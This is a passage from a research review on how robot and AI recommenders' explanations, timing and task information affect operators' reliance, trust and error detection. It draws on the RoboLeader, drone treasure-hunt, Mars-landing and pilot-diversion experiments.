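The second experiment had 60 new participants. The map now also marked possible dangers on the route that RoboLeader recommended, and RoboLeader's reasons were longer, with a weight for each danger. For example, a message might list a possible bomb as high, a possible sniper as medium and dense fog as low. In the third group, messages also gave the age of each item.

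| Message | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions (of 18) | Trust (12 to 84) | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 69% | 17% | 13.2 | 51.0 | 10.9 s |
| Reasons | 68% | 15% | 13.3 | 51.8 | 12.5 s |
| Reasons and ages of reports | 74% | 25% | 13.4 | 52.0 | 12.5 s |

These groups did not differ significantly in their decisions or trust. With the fuller map, people seemed less complacent even without reasons. They followed only 17% of the wrong advice, compared with 54% in the first experiment. But they also rejected 31% of the right advice, up from 7%, and made slightly fewer correct decisions overall.

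A measure from signal detection theory separates the ability to tell right advice from wrong advice from a general readiness to accept. It is

d′ = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed),

where z converts a share into its position on a normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Somebody who cannot tell right from wrong advice scores zero, whether they accept nearly everything or nearly nothing.

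In the first experiment, d′ was about 1.4 without a reason, 2.2 with one and 1.7 when the age of the report was added. In the second, it was about 1.5, 1.5 and 1.3 for the same three conditions. These figures are rough because they come from group averages rather than each person's answers. They suggest that when people were given no reasons, the fuller map made them readier to reject advice but barely better at telling which advice was wrong. The short reason in the first experiment did help people tell wrong advice from right.

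A likely explanation, according to Wright and colleagues, is that participants in the second experiment saw two pieces of information about the recommended route and only one about their original route, which gave them more grounds for rejecting the change. In the first experiment, participants saw nothing against the recommended route, and the researchers had told them it was at least as safe as the original. The experiments therefore differed in more than the amount of information, and Wright and colleagues advise caution in comparing them.

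Reasons could also do little to reduce over-reliance in the second experiment, because participants who saw none already accepted only one of the six wrong recommendations on average. Their main problem was rejecting good advice. A list of dangers, even a weighted one, evidently did not persuade participants that the recommended route was still better.

### Complacency or overload

People may accept wrong advice because they are complacent or because they considered the route carefully and misjudged it. Wright and colleagues used decision times to help distinguish these cases, assuming that complacent people decide quickly. In the first experiment, however, wrong acceptances were fastest in the group that made the fewest of them, averaging 6.1 seconds compared with about 8 seconds in the other two groups. Either the few mistakes in that group were its most careless ones, or speed is a poor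 sign of complacency.

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) analysed eye movements and responses in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*. They concluded that people given no reasons by the agent were probably complacent, while those given the most information were more likely overwhelmed by its amount or type.

In the first experiment, people who saw both the reason and the age of the report reported less time pressure (46 against 62 out of 100) and less frustration (34 against 49) than people who received only the reason. They also scored higher on questions about their surroundings. These results are easier to explain if they had left the route decisions to RoboLeader and turned their attention to other tasks, a possibility Wright and colleagues raise, than if they were overloaded with information.

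A questionnaire about attitudes to automation, which is supposed to measure people's potential for complacency, was also inconclusive. It predicted nothing important in the first experiment. In the second, high scorers rejected less of the wrong advice when they were shown the agent's reasons, as expected. But they also rejected more of the right advice and trusted the agent less, so they were not simply too willing to accept its recommendations.

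Other abilities also affected some results. In the first experiment, people who were good at picturing objects in three dimensions chose better routes than others in the group that received a reason, but not in the other two groups. In the second, people with better working memory followed wrong advice less often. Operators apparently need some skill to benefit from a map, a stream of messages and an agent's reasons when they have to combine all three.

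### The cost of reading reasons

Displaying the agent's reasons mostly did not raise workload in these experiments, although Chen and colleagues had predicted that it would. Overall workload ratings did not differ significantly in either RoboLeader experiment. In the second, the average fell slightly, from 67 without reasons to 61 with the longest messages. A reason can save effort if the operator would otherwise have to work out what the agent is reacting to.

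The test was easy, though, because once a participant acknowledged a recommendation, the simulation paused until they accepted or rejected it. They could read RoboLeader's reasons without missing a threat on the cameras or a message from the commander. A real convoy would keep moving, so the extra second or two that people spent on the longer messages would leave less time for their other tasks.

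The second experiment hints that extra information may reduce the number of threats people spot, even with the pause. People shown the agent's reasons spotted 47.7 threats on average, while those who also saw the ages of the reports spotted 40.3, a difference just short of statistical significance. Workload questionnaires alone would not have revealed this difference, because the group that spotted fewer threats did not report a higher workload.

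### Whether more information is better

Mercado and colleagues' results agree with the favourable review of transparent automation that the National Academies committee cited. But an average benefit across many displays does not mean that adding a line to one of them will help. The RoboLeader experiments are a reason to consider how each line affects the operator's decision.

The recommendation could be wrong only if the commander had cleared the danger, in which case the convoy should stay on its route. The short reason was useful because it was relevant to that condition. The number of hours since the report was also relevant, but only to someone who knew how quickly each kind of report goes out of date. It was a single number, so its length alone can hardly explain why the share of wrong advice followed more than doubled.

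Message length seems to have mattered less for these decisions. The longest messages in the second experiment listed three dangers, three weights and three ages, yet people who read them followed wrong advice less often than those who had seen one danger and one age in the first experiment. But they also took longer to decide, and the fuller map made people more willing to reject advice regardless of the messages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of message length.

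A third experiment could have separated the two explanations by teaching one group a rule for old reports, such as ignoring fog warnings after four hours, and showing another group an irrelevant number of the same length. The first group should do well if ambiguity was the problem, but both should do badly if any extra number distracts people.

An agent can also interpret a report's age for the operator. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Rovira and colleagues of a decision aid that used green, yellow and red to show how reliable each piece of information was, given its age. When the task became demanding, performance dropped less among people who saw the colours than among those who used the aid without them. For the convoy, a six-hour-old fog report could appear in red and a six-hour-old bomb report in yellow, so the operator would not have to work out how age affected the reliability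 of each.

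## Robots that explain when their advice or behaviour changes unexpectedly

RoboLeader gave its reasons with every recommendation. A robot can instead save its explanations for moments when its advice changes and the operator is likely to be confused. In a simulated treasure hunt, people followed the advice of a team of drones more often, and found more treasure, when the drones explained such changes by stating the benefit of the new route. But the drones' advice was good, so the experiment does not show whether such explanations would lead people to follow bad advice.

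### Keeping to the expected plan or explaining a better one

*Augmented Reality-Based Explainable AI Strategies for Establishing Appropriate Reliance and Trust*, by Luebbers, Tabrez and Hayes, summarises the earlier study that gave rise to the treasure hunt. Participants wore an augmented-reality headset and searched a grid of boxes for hidden mines with the help of a simulated drone. In one version, the headset drew arrows on the floor towards the box to search next. Whenever a new drone reading made another box look more promising, the arrows suddenly switched to that box. Participants found these "switchbacks" confusing and thought they made the drone seem unsure. Trust in the arrows also varied widely, with some participants assuming they were always right and others often ignoring them.

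A robot can avoid such confusion by keeping to the plan the person expects, even if it has found a better one, or by switching plans and explaining why. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) compared these options in a simulated disaster site, where rubble had made the human commander's map out of date. Plans that looked best on the commander's map needed no explanation but had an average cost of 16. The robot's own best plans had an average cost of 5.5, but to justify them it had to tell the commander about an average of 2.5 changes to the map. Compromise plans had an average cost of 8.5 and needed one change. The three averages come from different sets of problems, so they are only a rough guide to the trade-off.

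The 27 people who played the commander still asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the robot kept to the expected plan, the one that was already the best on their own map.

### When an explanation is worth the interruption

In *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2023) developed a rule for when a robot should change its advice silently and when it should explain the change. In their game, a person searches a maze for buried treasure while drones with unreliable detectors fly overhead. The drones map how likely each square is to hold treasure, update the map after each reading, and then recommend a path to a dig site.

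The rule weighs the *value of information*, meaning the benefit of telling the person something, against the cost of interrupting them. It estimates the benefit from how far the new advice departs from what the person expects. One part of this is the gap in expected reward:

D = |reward the drones expect from the new path − reward the person expects from their own path|

The other part is the difference between the paths themselves:

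T = Σ gᵈ

The sum covers every square that is on one path but not the other. Here d is the straight-line distance from the person to the square, and g is a number below 1, so differences close to the person count for more. The value of an explanation is then

V = max(aD, bT, cD + kT),

and the drones explain only if V is greater than the cost C. Designers choose C and the weights a, b, c and k for each task. Because the formula takes the largest of the three terms, a big gap in either reward or path can trigger an explanation, and so can two moderate gaps together.

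The drones cannot observe what the person expects, so they assume that the person still has in mind the last path they recommended and the reward predicted for it at the time.

Suppose that the old path runs three squares east to a spot with a 50% chance of treasure, and the new one runs three squares north to a spot with an 80% chance. Then D is 0.3. With g = 0.8, each path contributes 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95, so T is 3.9. Let the weights be a = 5, b = 0.5, c = 3 and k = 0.3, and let C be 2. The three terms are

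- aD = 5 × 0.3 = 1.5,
- bT = 0.5 × 3.9 = 1.95, and
- cD + kT = 0.9 + 1.17 = 2.07.

The largest term is just above 2, so the drones explain the change. Now suppose the paths share their first five squares and then separate, one going three squares east and the other three squares north. T falls to about 1.5 and the largest term is 1.5, so the drones change the path without explaining it.

This rule measures surprise, which differs somewhat from how useful an explanation would be. For example, a new reading might cut the chance of treasure at the old spot from 50% to 5%, while the next best spot has a 50% chance. Switching would improve the person's chances by 45 percentage points. But D is zero, because the person still expects a 50% chance on the old path and the drones calculate a 50% chance on the new one. Only the difference between the paths can then trigger an explanation. By contrast,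 the measure Guo and colleagues proposed for the value of an explanation counts only how much it can improve the decision.

The rule also misses errors that do not change. If a faulty detector leads the drones to recommend the same empty square turn after turn, both gaps stay at zero and the drones never explain, even to an operator who doubted the advice from the start.

### Evidence on timing

Luebbers and colleagues tested the rule with ten graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction. These experts watched videos of three 21-turn games. The videos paused whenever the drones could offer an explanation, and the experts rated how useful one would be at that point.

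| Timing | Explanations in 21 turns | Average usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Every turn | 21 | 2.34 |
| Every fourth turn | 5 | 2.74 |
| When the rule chose | 5 | 4.16 |

The last two strategies gave the same number of explanations, so the higher rating came from the choice of moments and not just from interrupting less often. But the experts rated usefulness while watching a game, without having to make any decisions. In the later experiment with players, every group that received explanations got them at moments chosen by the rule, so no experiment has shown that this timing leads to better decisions than explaining every turn.

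People seem to want explanations mainly when something surprises them. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) surveyed 33 people who read about a kitchen robot that did unexpected things, such as opening the dishwasher before collecting any cups. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. Participants preferred explanations that gave the key circumstance behind the action, such as that the robot couldn't open the dishwasher with its hands full. They rated these 4.38 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 1.59 for a statement of the robot's overall goal.

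The same researchers propose a simpler timing rule. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions a person would expect next. If its next action is not on the list, it explains the action and then adds it, so it does not explain the same sequence again. The rule assumes that one explanation is enough for the person to remember.

A robot can also time its explanations to the person's mistakes instead of its own changes of plan. *Autonomous Policy Explanations for Effective Human-Machine Teaming* (Tabrez, 2024) describes a robot arm that played a colour-based version of sudoku with a partner and explained mistakes the partner was about to make. The rate of irreversible mistakes was 20% with these explanations and 80% without them. This timing better matches the value of information because it targets decisions that are about to go wrong. However, the robot has to know the right answer,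 and an operator cannot assume that drones with unreliable detectors do.

### Comparing the old advice with the new

A person who sees the path suddenly change probably wants to know why the new path is better than the old one. A *contrastive explanation* answers the question "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q is the alternative the person had in mind. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from a counterfactual explanation, such as telling the operator that a quiet microphone would have changed the scout robot's advice. The same robot might give the contrastive explanation "Using gear adds 40 seconds, but going without it would add 90 on average." The two kinds of explanation are harder to tell apart when there are only two options.

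The robot has to predict which alternative the person has in mind. Buçinca and colleagues trained a model on ordinary people's choices of exercise for fictional characters, then used its prediction as the alternative. In their experiment with 628 people, those who received these explanations later chose better on their own than those who received explanations of the AI system's choice alone. They answered 47% of the final questions correctly, while people who had practised without AI answered 32% correctly. The treasure-hunting drones used a simpler method, taking their own previous advice as the alternative.

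Luebbers and colleagues used four kinds of explanation to compare the old and new paths. An environment explanation shows the evidence about where the treasure is. A policy explanation states the result of following each path, so "outcome explanation" is a clearer name. Either can be local, covering only the next goal, or global, covering the whole maze or the rest of the game.

| Explanation | What the person receives |
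|---|---|
| Local environment | The chances of treasure at the old and new goals, before and after the latest readings |
| Global environment | The same chances on a coloured map of the whole maze |
| Local outcome | The average number of moves needed to find a treasure on each path |
| Global outcome | The average number of treasures the person would find overall with each path |

With an environment explanation, a person can see whether the new goal is much more promising or only slightly better, and whether a third spot also looks good. An outcome explanation is quicker to read but gives the person little to question. The global version is also the least exact of the four. Luebbers and colleagues could estimate the number of moves to the next treasure fairly directly, but used a rule of thumb for the total by the end of the game.

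*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) includes a requirement that decision aids give both their reasons and the consequences of possible actions. Each group in the treasure hunt got only one of these, so the results cannot show how well the two work together.

### What happened in the treasure hunt

Luebbers and colleagues recruited 104 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk for the main experiment and excluded 13 who found no treasure or were repeatedly inactive for long periods, which left 91. Each person played two rounds of 60 turns in a maze with 25 treasures and earned five cents per treasure. A green line always showed the recommended path. Four groups of 17 to 19 people each received one type of explanation whenever the timing rule triggered it, and a fifth group of 19 received none. The table combines the local and global versions. Its last three rows cover only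 the 80 people whose questionnaires were usable.

| Average | Outcome explanations | Environment explanations | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves that followed the advice | 83.1% | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| The same, on turns chosen for an explanation | 55.5% | 44.9% | 48.5% |
| Treasures found | 8.89 | 7.38 | 6.32 |
| Time per move | 1.35 s | 2.06 s | 1.90 s |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.05 | 5.03 | 4.87 |
| Perceived intelligence of the system (1 to 7) | 4.73 | 5.47 | 5.27 |
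| Clarity and usefulness of explanations (1 to 7) | 4.28 | 5.20 | – |

People given outcome explanations followed more advice, found more treasure and moved faster than either of the other groups, and all of these differences were significant. Environment explanations did not significantly improve compliance or the amount of treasure found compared with no explanation. Of the four types of explanation, the global outcome explanation did best, with 84.7% compliance and 9.28 treasures.

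In the questionnaires, people rated environment explanations significantly clearer and more useful than outcome explanations, and rated the drones that gave them significantly higher for trust and intelligence. However, neither kind of explanation differed significantly from silence on trust or perceived intelligence. Workload ratings did not differ significantly between any of the groups. Like the cadets who heard only the scout robot's verdict, people given outcome explanations followed advice from a system they did not trust especially highly.

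The second row of the table complicates the result. For the group without explanations, Luebbers and colleagues recorded the turns on which the rule would have triggered one. People followed the advice on only 48.5% of those turns, compared with 70.5% overall, so the rule did find moments when people tended to reject the new path. On these turns, outcome explanations did significantly better than environment explanations, but not significantly better than no explanation.

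The outcome group's lead over the silent group was 7 percentage points on the chosen turns and nearly 13 overall. Much of the overall lead must therefore have come from turns without an explanation. Perhaps a few messages about expected gains made people more willing to follow the green line in general. People who rejected a change at first may also have accepted the new path a move or two later. The averages cannot show which of these happened. With groups this small, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect on the chosen turns.

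On the chosen turns, people took 2.93 seconds per move with environment explanations, compared with 1.70 with outcome explanations. The map alternated between the old and new probabilities every 1.5 seconds, and the wait to see both could account for most of the difference. Luebbers and colleagues instead interpret the extra time as a sign of more active, analytical thinking.

### Persuading and informing

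An explanation can *persuade* people to follow advice, whether it is right or wrong, or *inform* them so that they can better tell right advice from wrong. The treasure hunt cannot separate these effects because the drones were competent. People who followed them more found more treasure, with a correlation of 0.77, so any message that increased compliance would probably have improved the results. Luebbers and colleagues warn that if the recommendations had been poor, people would probably have relied on them too much and done significantly worse.

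How much persuasion helps depends on how often the advice is right. Let r be the share of advice that is right. When the operator has two options, an explanation changes the share of correct decisions by

r × (rise in right advice followed) − (1 − r) × (rise in wrong advice followed).

Suppose an explanation makes people follow all advice 10 percentage points more often. If 90% of the advice is right, the share of correct decisions rises by 8 points, although people are no better at spotting errors. If only 40% is right, the share falls by 2 points. Persuasion can be harmful even when most advice is right if following bad advice does much more harm than following good advice does good, as with a scout robot whose few mistakes are deadly.

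*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) measured both parts of this formula in an experiment with an AI system instead of a robot. The 240 participants judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they followed also rose, from 60.0% to 62.3%, but not significantly. By the formula, correct decisions should rise by 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3, or about 2.9 points, which matches the observed increase. The explanations therefore improved decisions without measurably helping people to identify wrong advice.

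Some participants also saw what the system concluded from the photographs alone and from the car's specifications alone. This made them follow both right and wrong advice significantly more often, but only when the two conclusions agreed, which they treated as evidence that the advice was right. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the system was equally accurate whether the two agreed or not. With the scout robot, disagreement between the camera and microphone was a real sign that the advice might be wrong, and people who could see it made better decisions.

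An explanation can help people reject bad advice if it contains some sign of the error. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, had 30 people direct a simulated self-driving car through a city with roadblocks. About 30% of the time, the car recommended the opposite of the best direction and gave a flawed reason. For example, any mention of the weather meant that the advice was wrong. Participants had learned to recognise such reasons beforehand, and they made fewer mistakes when the explanations were sentences than when they were decision trees or highlighted images. The experiment shows that some formats make a known warning sign easier to notice, although a real recommender's explanations rarely contain such a reliable sign of error.

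The explainer can also be persuasive. In *Let people fail!*, Matarese, Rea and colleagues (2024) asked people to learn to run a simulated nuclear power plant with advice from either a computer or a humanoid robot. After asking for a contrastive explanation of advice that differed from their own choice, people switched to the advice in 65% of cases with the robot and 47% with the computer. The comparison is weak because each group had only about 11 people, and the robot groups were in Italy while the computer groups were in Germany. Another 11 people who learned without help scored higher on the final test than three of the four groups with an adviser, so following explained advice evidently taught people less than making their own mistakes.

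Greater transparency does not always prevent over-reliance either. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), when a family healthcare robot contradicted a human's memory, people tended to believe the robot, whether it communicated with low or high transparency.

Luebbers and colleagues recommend outcome explanations when the robot is competent or the person is not, and environment explanations when the robot is less competent or the person is an expert. They also sketch an augmented-reality display that chooses between the two according to the drone's confidence. This would work if the confidence were accurate, but a drone with a wrong model of its own detector could be confident and mistaken, like the scout robot with the misjudged camera. It would then give the more persuasive explanation when the person most needed to question its advice.

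Environment explanations are a plausible choice for an unreliable robot because they give people something to check. But the treasure hunt experiment shows only that people followed good advice less often when they got environment explanations than when they got outcome explanations. To find out whether environment explanations inform people better, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with drones that were sometimes wrong and count how often each group rejected the bad paths.

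### A robot that leaves the planned path

The same question arises when a robot changes its behaviour instead of its advice. In *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024), 82 people accompanied a four-legged robot on a virtual military mission. They had to reach a drop zone in time to collect supplies and count suspicious barrels on the way. In a training mission, the robot followed the planned route over a bridge, but in the main mission it unexpectedly turned off this route before the river came into view.

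For half the participants, the robot turned silently. For the others, it said that it had found a faster route because the river had dried up, and it also gave them short progress updates throughout both missions. At the end, half of each group learned that the shortcut had worked and they had arrived two minutes early. The rest learned that the riverbed had turned to quicksand and the mission had failed.

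Trust fell when the robot turned silently but stayed stable when it gave a reason. Right after the turn, trust was 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale with an explanation than without one, and the gap was still 0.8 points at the end. The mission's outcome had a larger effect, with trust 1.6 points higher after success than after failure. The explanations did not increase workload or affect how well people counted the barrels.

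Kox and colleagues conclude that the explanation prevented an unjustified loss of trust, but that is true only for the people whose shortcut worked. The robot gave the same reason to people whose shortcut failed, which kept their trust high just before a mistake. When the robot gave no explanation, trust fell even if it had found a better route. The explanation raised trust without making it better calibrated, because nobody could see the river to check the stated reason and tell a good detour from a bad one.

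Giving a wrong reason also did not measurably add to the loss of trust. Trust fell by about as much after failure whether or not the robot had explained why it turned, although Kox and colleagues had expected the explanation to soften the disappointment.

The robot's voice may explain part of the effect, since the silent robot never spoke. However, the spoken updates made no significant difference to trust during training, when the robot kept to the plan. This suggests that the reason the robot gave for the turn mattered more than speech itself.

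Participants had to stay close to the robot and could not refuse the detour, so the experiment measured their trust but not whether they would rely on the robot's advice. Kox and colleagues suggest that in practice a robot should ask permission before it departs from a plan, or that people should agree beforehand on when it may do so without asking. Asking permission would turn the detour into a recommendation, and an experiment could then count how often the robot's stated reason led people to accept a shortcut through quicksand.

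## Giving the operator task information while the recommender stays closed

The treasure-hunting drones could report their evidence or the expected result of their advice. Some recommenders can report neither, for example because the manufacturer keeps the software secret or an existing system would cost too much to change. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology propose leaving such a recommender closed and giving the operator information about the task instead, so that the operator can form a judgment and compare it with the advice. In their experiments, people who had this information followed wrong advice less often. However, the researchers had designed the recommender's mistakes so that beginners could detect them, and participants had no time limit.

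### Landing a probe on Mars

Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) argue in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* that recommenders leave people out of the early part of a decision. The software gathers and interprets the facts, and the person sees only the result. An explanation that arrives with the advice still leaves the person working backwards from the answer. The researchers therefore provide *contextual information*, facts about the situation that the recommender also uses, before the recommender gives any advice.

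They tested this with online participants who played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars. For each landing, the participant went through three steps:

1. They looked at three screens showing the positions of navigation satellites, the locations of dust storms and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. They judged whether conditions were safe or risky, then learned what the "mission computer" had concluded.
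2. They saw six charts of the computer's proposed landing path, covering matters such as speed and heating, with the dangerous ranges shaded. They decided whether to land or abort.
3. The computer revealed whether it advised landing, and they made a final decision.

A control group skipped the first step. Some of the others only looked at the three screens, while the rest also answered a question about each one, such as which satellite was closest to Mars. Within each of these groups, some participants also had to mark every chart as good, bad or maybe.

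The researchers scripted the computer's advice to be always right for the first 90 participants. For another 90, it was right in 60% of landings and failed in particular weather conditions, which the researchers did not reveal. Participants had to do well in six practice landings before the ten that counted, and they got no feedback during those ten.

### Noticing that an option fails

An example with invented numbers shows how an operator can catch a mistake without knowing how the computer reasons. Suppose that the computer rates the satellites, the entry angle and the weather from 0 to 10, and advises landing if their weighted average is above 6. The satellites and the angle both rate 9, but the weather rates only 2 because a dust storm covers the landing site. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is

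0.4 × 9 + 0.4 × 9 + 0.2 × 2 = 7.6,

so the computer advises landing. An operator who has seen the weather screen, and knows that a storm over the site rules out a landing, can reject this advice whatever the weights are.

The check works because the storm alone settles the decision. If the dust were only light, the operator would need to know how much a good entry angle makes up for it. The operator and the computer could then weigh the same facts differently, so a disagreement would not show which of them was wrong.

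### What the information changed

*Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making*, by Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, reports results for the computer that was always right. Before seeing its advice, participants without contextual information made the same choice as the computer roughly 60% to 85% of the time, compared with 80% to 95% for those who had the information. After seeing the advice, all groups agreed with it about 90% of the time. The information improved people's first judgments, but those without it did about as well once they had seen the computer's correct advice.

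People without the task information switched to the computer's advice significantly more often. The advice was never wrong, so every switch corrected a mistake, but Srivastava and colleagues called the switching over-reliance.

The less reliable computer was a better test:

| Measure | How the researchers obtained it | Effect of contextual information |
|---|---|---|
| First judgment | Agreement with the computer before seeing its advice | 55–70% with the information, 60–75% without; not significant |
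| Final judgment | Agreement after seeing the advice | Not significant (p = 0.08) |
| Detection of errors | Final agreement when the advice was wrong | Fell towards 40%; significant (p = 0.0006) |
| Trust in the computer's ability | Questionnaire after the ten landings, from −3 to 3 | Slightly lower; not significant (p = 0.48) |

Overall agreement hardly changed because people with task information followed wrong advice less often and, if anything, right advice more often. They still accepted about four in ten wrong recommendations. They also reported more effort and mental demand.

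*Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, the journal version of this work, reports that the information calibrated people's trust and that participants could pinpoint the computer's limits. The evidence for both claims is indirect, because trust ratings did not change significantly and the researchers do not describe asking participants when the computer failed. Someone who rejects a landing because of a storm may have learned nothing about the computer. Similarly, the cadets who worked with the scout robot made better decisions but could not identify its fault.

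The computer was also partly open to people who received the information, because the first step showed them its assessment of the conditions. This assessment was always correct, even when the later advice was wrong. If the computer rated the conditions as risky and then advised landing, the contradiction was a sign that the advice might be wrong. A group that saw the three screens without the computer's assessment would have shown how much the facts alone contributed.

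### Comparison with an explanation

Srivastava and Feigh (2024), in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, compared contextual information with explanations. Their analysis covered 180 people who worked with a computer recommender that was right 60% of the time. Four groups received contextual information, a one-sentence explanation of the advice, both, or neither. Final decisions were correct about 70% of the time with neither aid and about 80% of the time with either or both. All three aided groups did significantly better than the unaided group, but did not differ significantly from one another.

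These figures allow a rough estimate of how people used the advice. If those with contextual information followed 40% of the wrong advice, they must have followed a share R of the right advice such that

0.6R + 0.4 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.8,

which gives an R of about 93%. If people without an aid followed between 85% and 93% of the right advice, they followed between about 53% and 65% of the wrong advice.

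The explanations named two or three of the charts as the reason for the advice. When the advice was wrong, the researchers chose charts that were ambiguous or contradicted it, so a participant who checked them could find the mistake. This advantage is unusual, though the flawed reasons that the simulated self-driving car gave also had it.

Srivastava and Feigh conclude that contextual information reduces over-reliance better than explanations do, because people who received only an explanation switched to the computer's advice slightly more often. But this measure counts switches to right and wrong advice together. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) separates them by comparing the person's first decision with the advice:

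| First decision | Advice | Person switches | Person does not switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Correct reliance on AI | Incorrect self-reliance |

If a person's first decision already matches the advice, nobody can tell whether they relied on the advice. Contextual information may therefore reduce switching simply because people who have it make fewer mistakes in their first decisions.

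The results also call for caution because the researchers did not assign people to all four groups at random at the same time. Data for the groups with no aid and with contextual information came from the earlier experiments. The published p-value for switching, below 0.0001, does not match the reported test statistic, which implies about 0.02. The paper also gives a baseline time of roughly three seconds per landing, hardly enough to read six charts, so the actual increase in time is unclear.

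The practical argument for giving the operator contextual information is that it is already an input to the recommender and does not depend on the type of model. But someone still has to know which inputs the recommender uses, and a manufacturer that hides its software may hide those too.

### The value and cost of judging first

Everyone in the Mars experiments, including the control group, made a decision before seeing the advice. The experiments therefore show the effect of having more information, not of deciding first.

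A first judgment is most useful if the operator is good at the task. Let h be the probability that the operator is right alone and r the probability that the recommender is right, and assume that their errors are independent. With two options, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, and the probability that it is the recommender is

r(1 − h) / [r(1 − h) + h(1 − r)].

If h is 0.85 and r is 0.6, this is 0.09 / 0.43, or about 21%, so the operator should keep the first judgment. If r is 0.9, it rises to about 61%, and the operator should switch. In general, the operator should go with whichever is right more often, the operator or the recommender, unless details of the case suggest otherwise.

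It is unclear from the Mars results whether the computer's advice helped at all in the second experiment. With the perfect computer, people's first judgments based on contextual information were right 80% to 95% of the time. If people judged equally well in the second experiment, they could have ignored the computer and done at least as well as the 80% they achieved with it. For that experiment, Srivastava and colleagues report how often first judgments agreed with the computer, but not how often they were right.

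Confidence is one possible sign of whether the operator or the recommender is right in a particular case. In a simulated task where people operate a robot remotely, *Enhancing Joint Human-AI Inference in Robot Missions* (2025) applies a rule based on which partner is more confident. The rule requires a confidence figure from the recommender, and a completely closed recommender does not provide one.

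Judging first can also make people stick to their mistakes. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 clinicians on 12 simulated cases of injured children. The clinicians listened to a report of about 90 seconds and then had 30 seconds to finish deciding whether the child needed treatments such as a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. In some cases a display summarised the findings during the report, and in others it also gave a recommendation at the end. The recommendations were right 75% of the time.

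Many clinicians had made up their minds before the recommendation appeared. They kept 29 of their 31 correct initial answers when the recommendation was wrong, but corrected only 15 of their 66 wrong ones when it was right. Mastrianni and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which asking people to decide first made them accept less advice, whether it was right or wrong.

The summary alone did not significantly increase the odds of a correct decision (odds ratio 1.26), but the summary and recommendations together did (1.80). The difference between the two displays was not significant, so the experiment does not show that adding the recommendations helped. The summary may have helped less than the Mars screens because the clinicians heard the same facts in the report anyway, while the Mars control group never learned about the weather.

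### A fact that the recommender leaves out

The Georgia Tech researchers gave operators the same contextual information that the computer used. This can reveal that a recommender has misjudged a fact, but not that it has overlooked one. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, gave 32 professional pilots a problem in which the recommender had overlooked a fact. On a simulated flight to Hamburg, the pilots learned that the airport had closed. The software ranked nearby Hanover first, but did not account for the other aircraft that would divert there.

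Eight pilots used each version of the software, and all versions included a table of facts about the surrounding airports.

| What the software added to the table | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Highlighted problems, from before the emergency | 4 of 8 |
| Highlighted problems, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the version that showed recommendations alone was significantly worse than the plain table. The researchers had told the pilots that the software used only the information in the table, but most of those who saw only recommendations still overlooked the traffic. The two in that group who considered the traffic had both set the recommendations aside and reasoned for themselves.

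Task information can also influence people's decisions. The software highlighted slightly wet runways in red at some airports, including Berlin, and pilots found this hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe. Information for the operator should therefore cover what matters to the decision, including facts the recommender leaves out, without making minor problems look serious.

Preparation can make independent judgment faster. In another scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea. Pilots who had already used the display to consider possible airports, and then saw recommendations, decided 82 seconds faster on average than those who saw only recommendations. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The benefit was smaller after an engine failure, because the pilots spent several minutes dealing with the engine and the aircraft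 had flown farther by the time they chose an airport.

### Using the method with robots

None of these experiments used a physical robot, but the simple check in the dust-storm example is the part most likely to carry over to one. A rescuer who knows that a stairwell has collapsed can reject a robot's route through it without knowing how the robot plans. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* also requires that the operator have enough information about the developing event to intervene, and lists this separately from explanations of the advice.

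But operators often see the site only through the robot. If its camera misses a gunman, a screen of task information based on the same camera won't show him either. The Mars participants had accurate screens, so they could catch the computer's errors of judgment. To catch a robot's sensing errors, an operator needs another source, such as the scout robot's microphone or the commander's messages in the RoboLeader experiments.

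Sometimes the operator can get the necessary task information only from the robot. If only the robot can measure the gas in a tunnel, a rescuer may know which concentration is dangerous and still be unable to judge whether the tunnel is safe. Background information, such as a record of earlier leaks, might justify caution but could not replace the reading.

Researchers have also not tested the Georgia Tech method with people who must watch a moving robot, do other work and decide within seconds. Participants in the study handled one landing at a time, with no deadline. Operators in the field might have to study the map and agree on reasons to refuse advice before the mission starts, then update their understanding as conditions change.

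## Recommenders that estimate and influence the operator's trust

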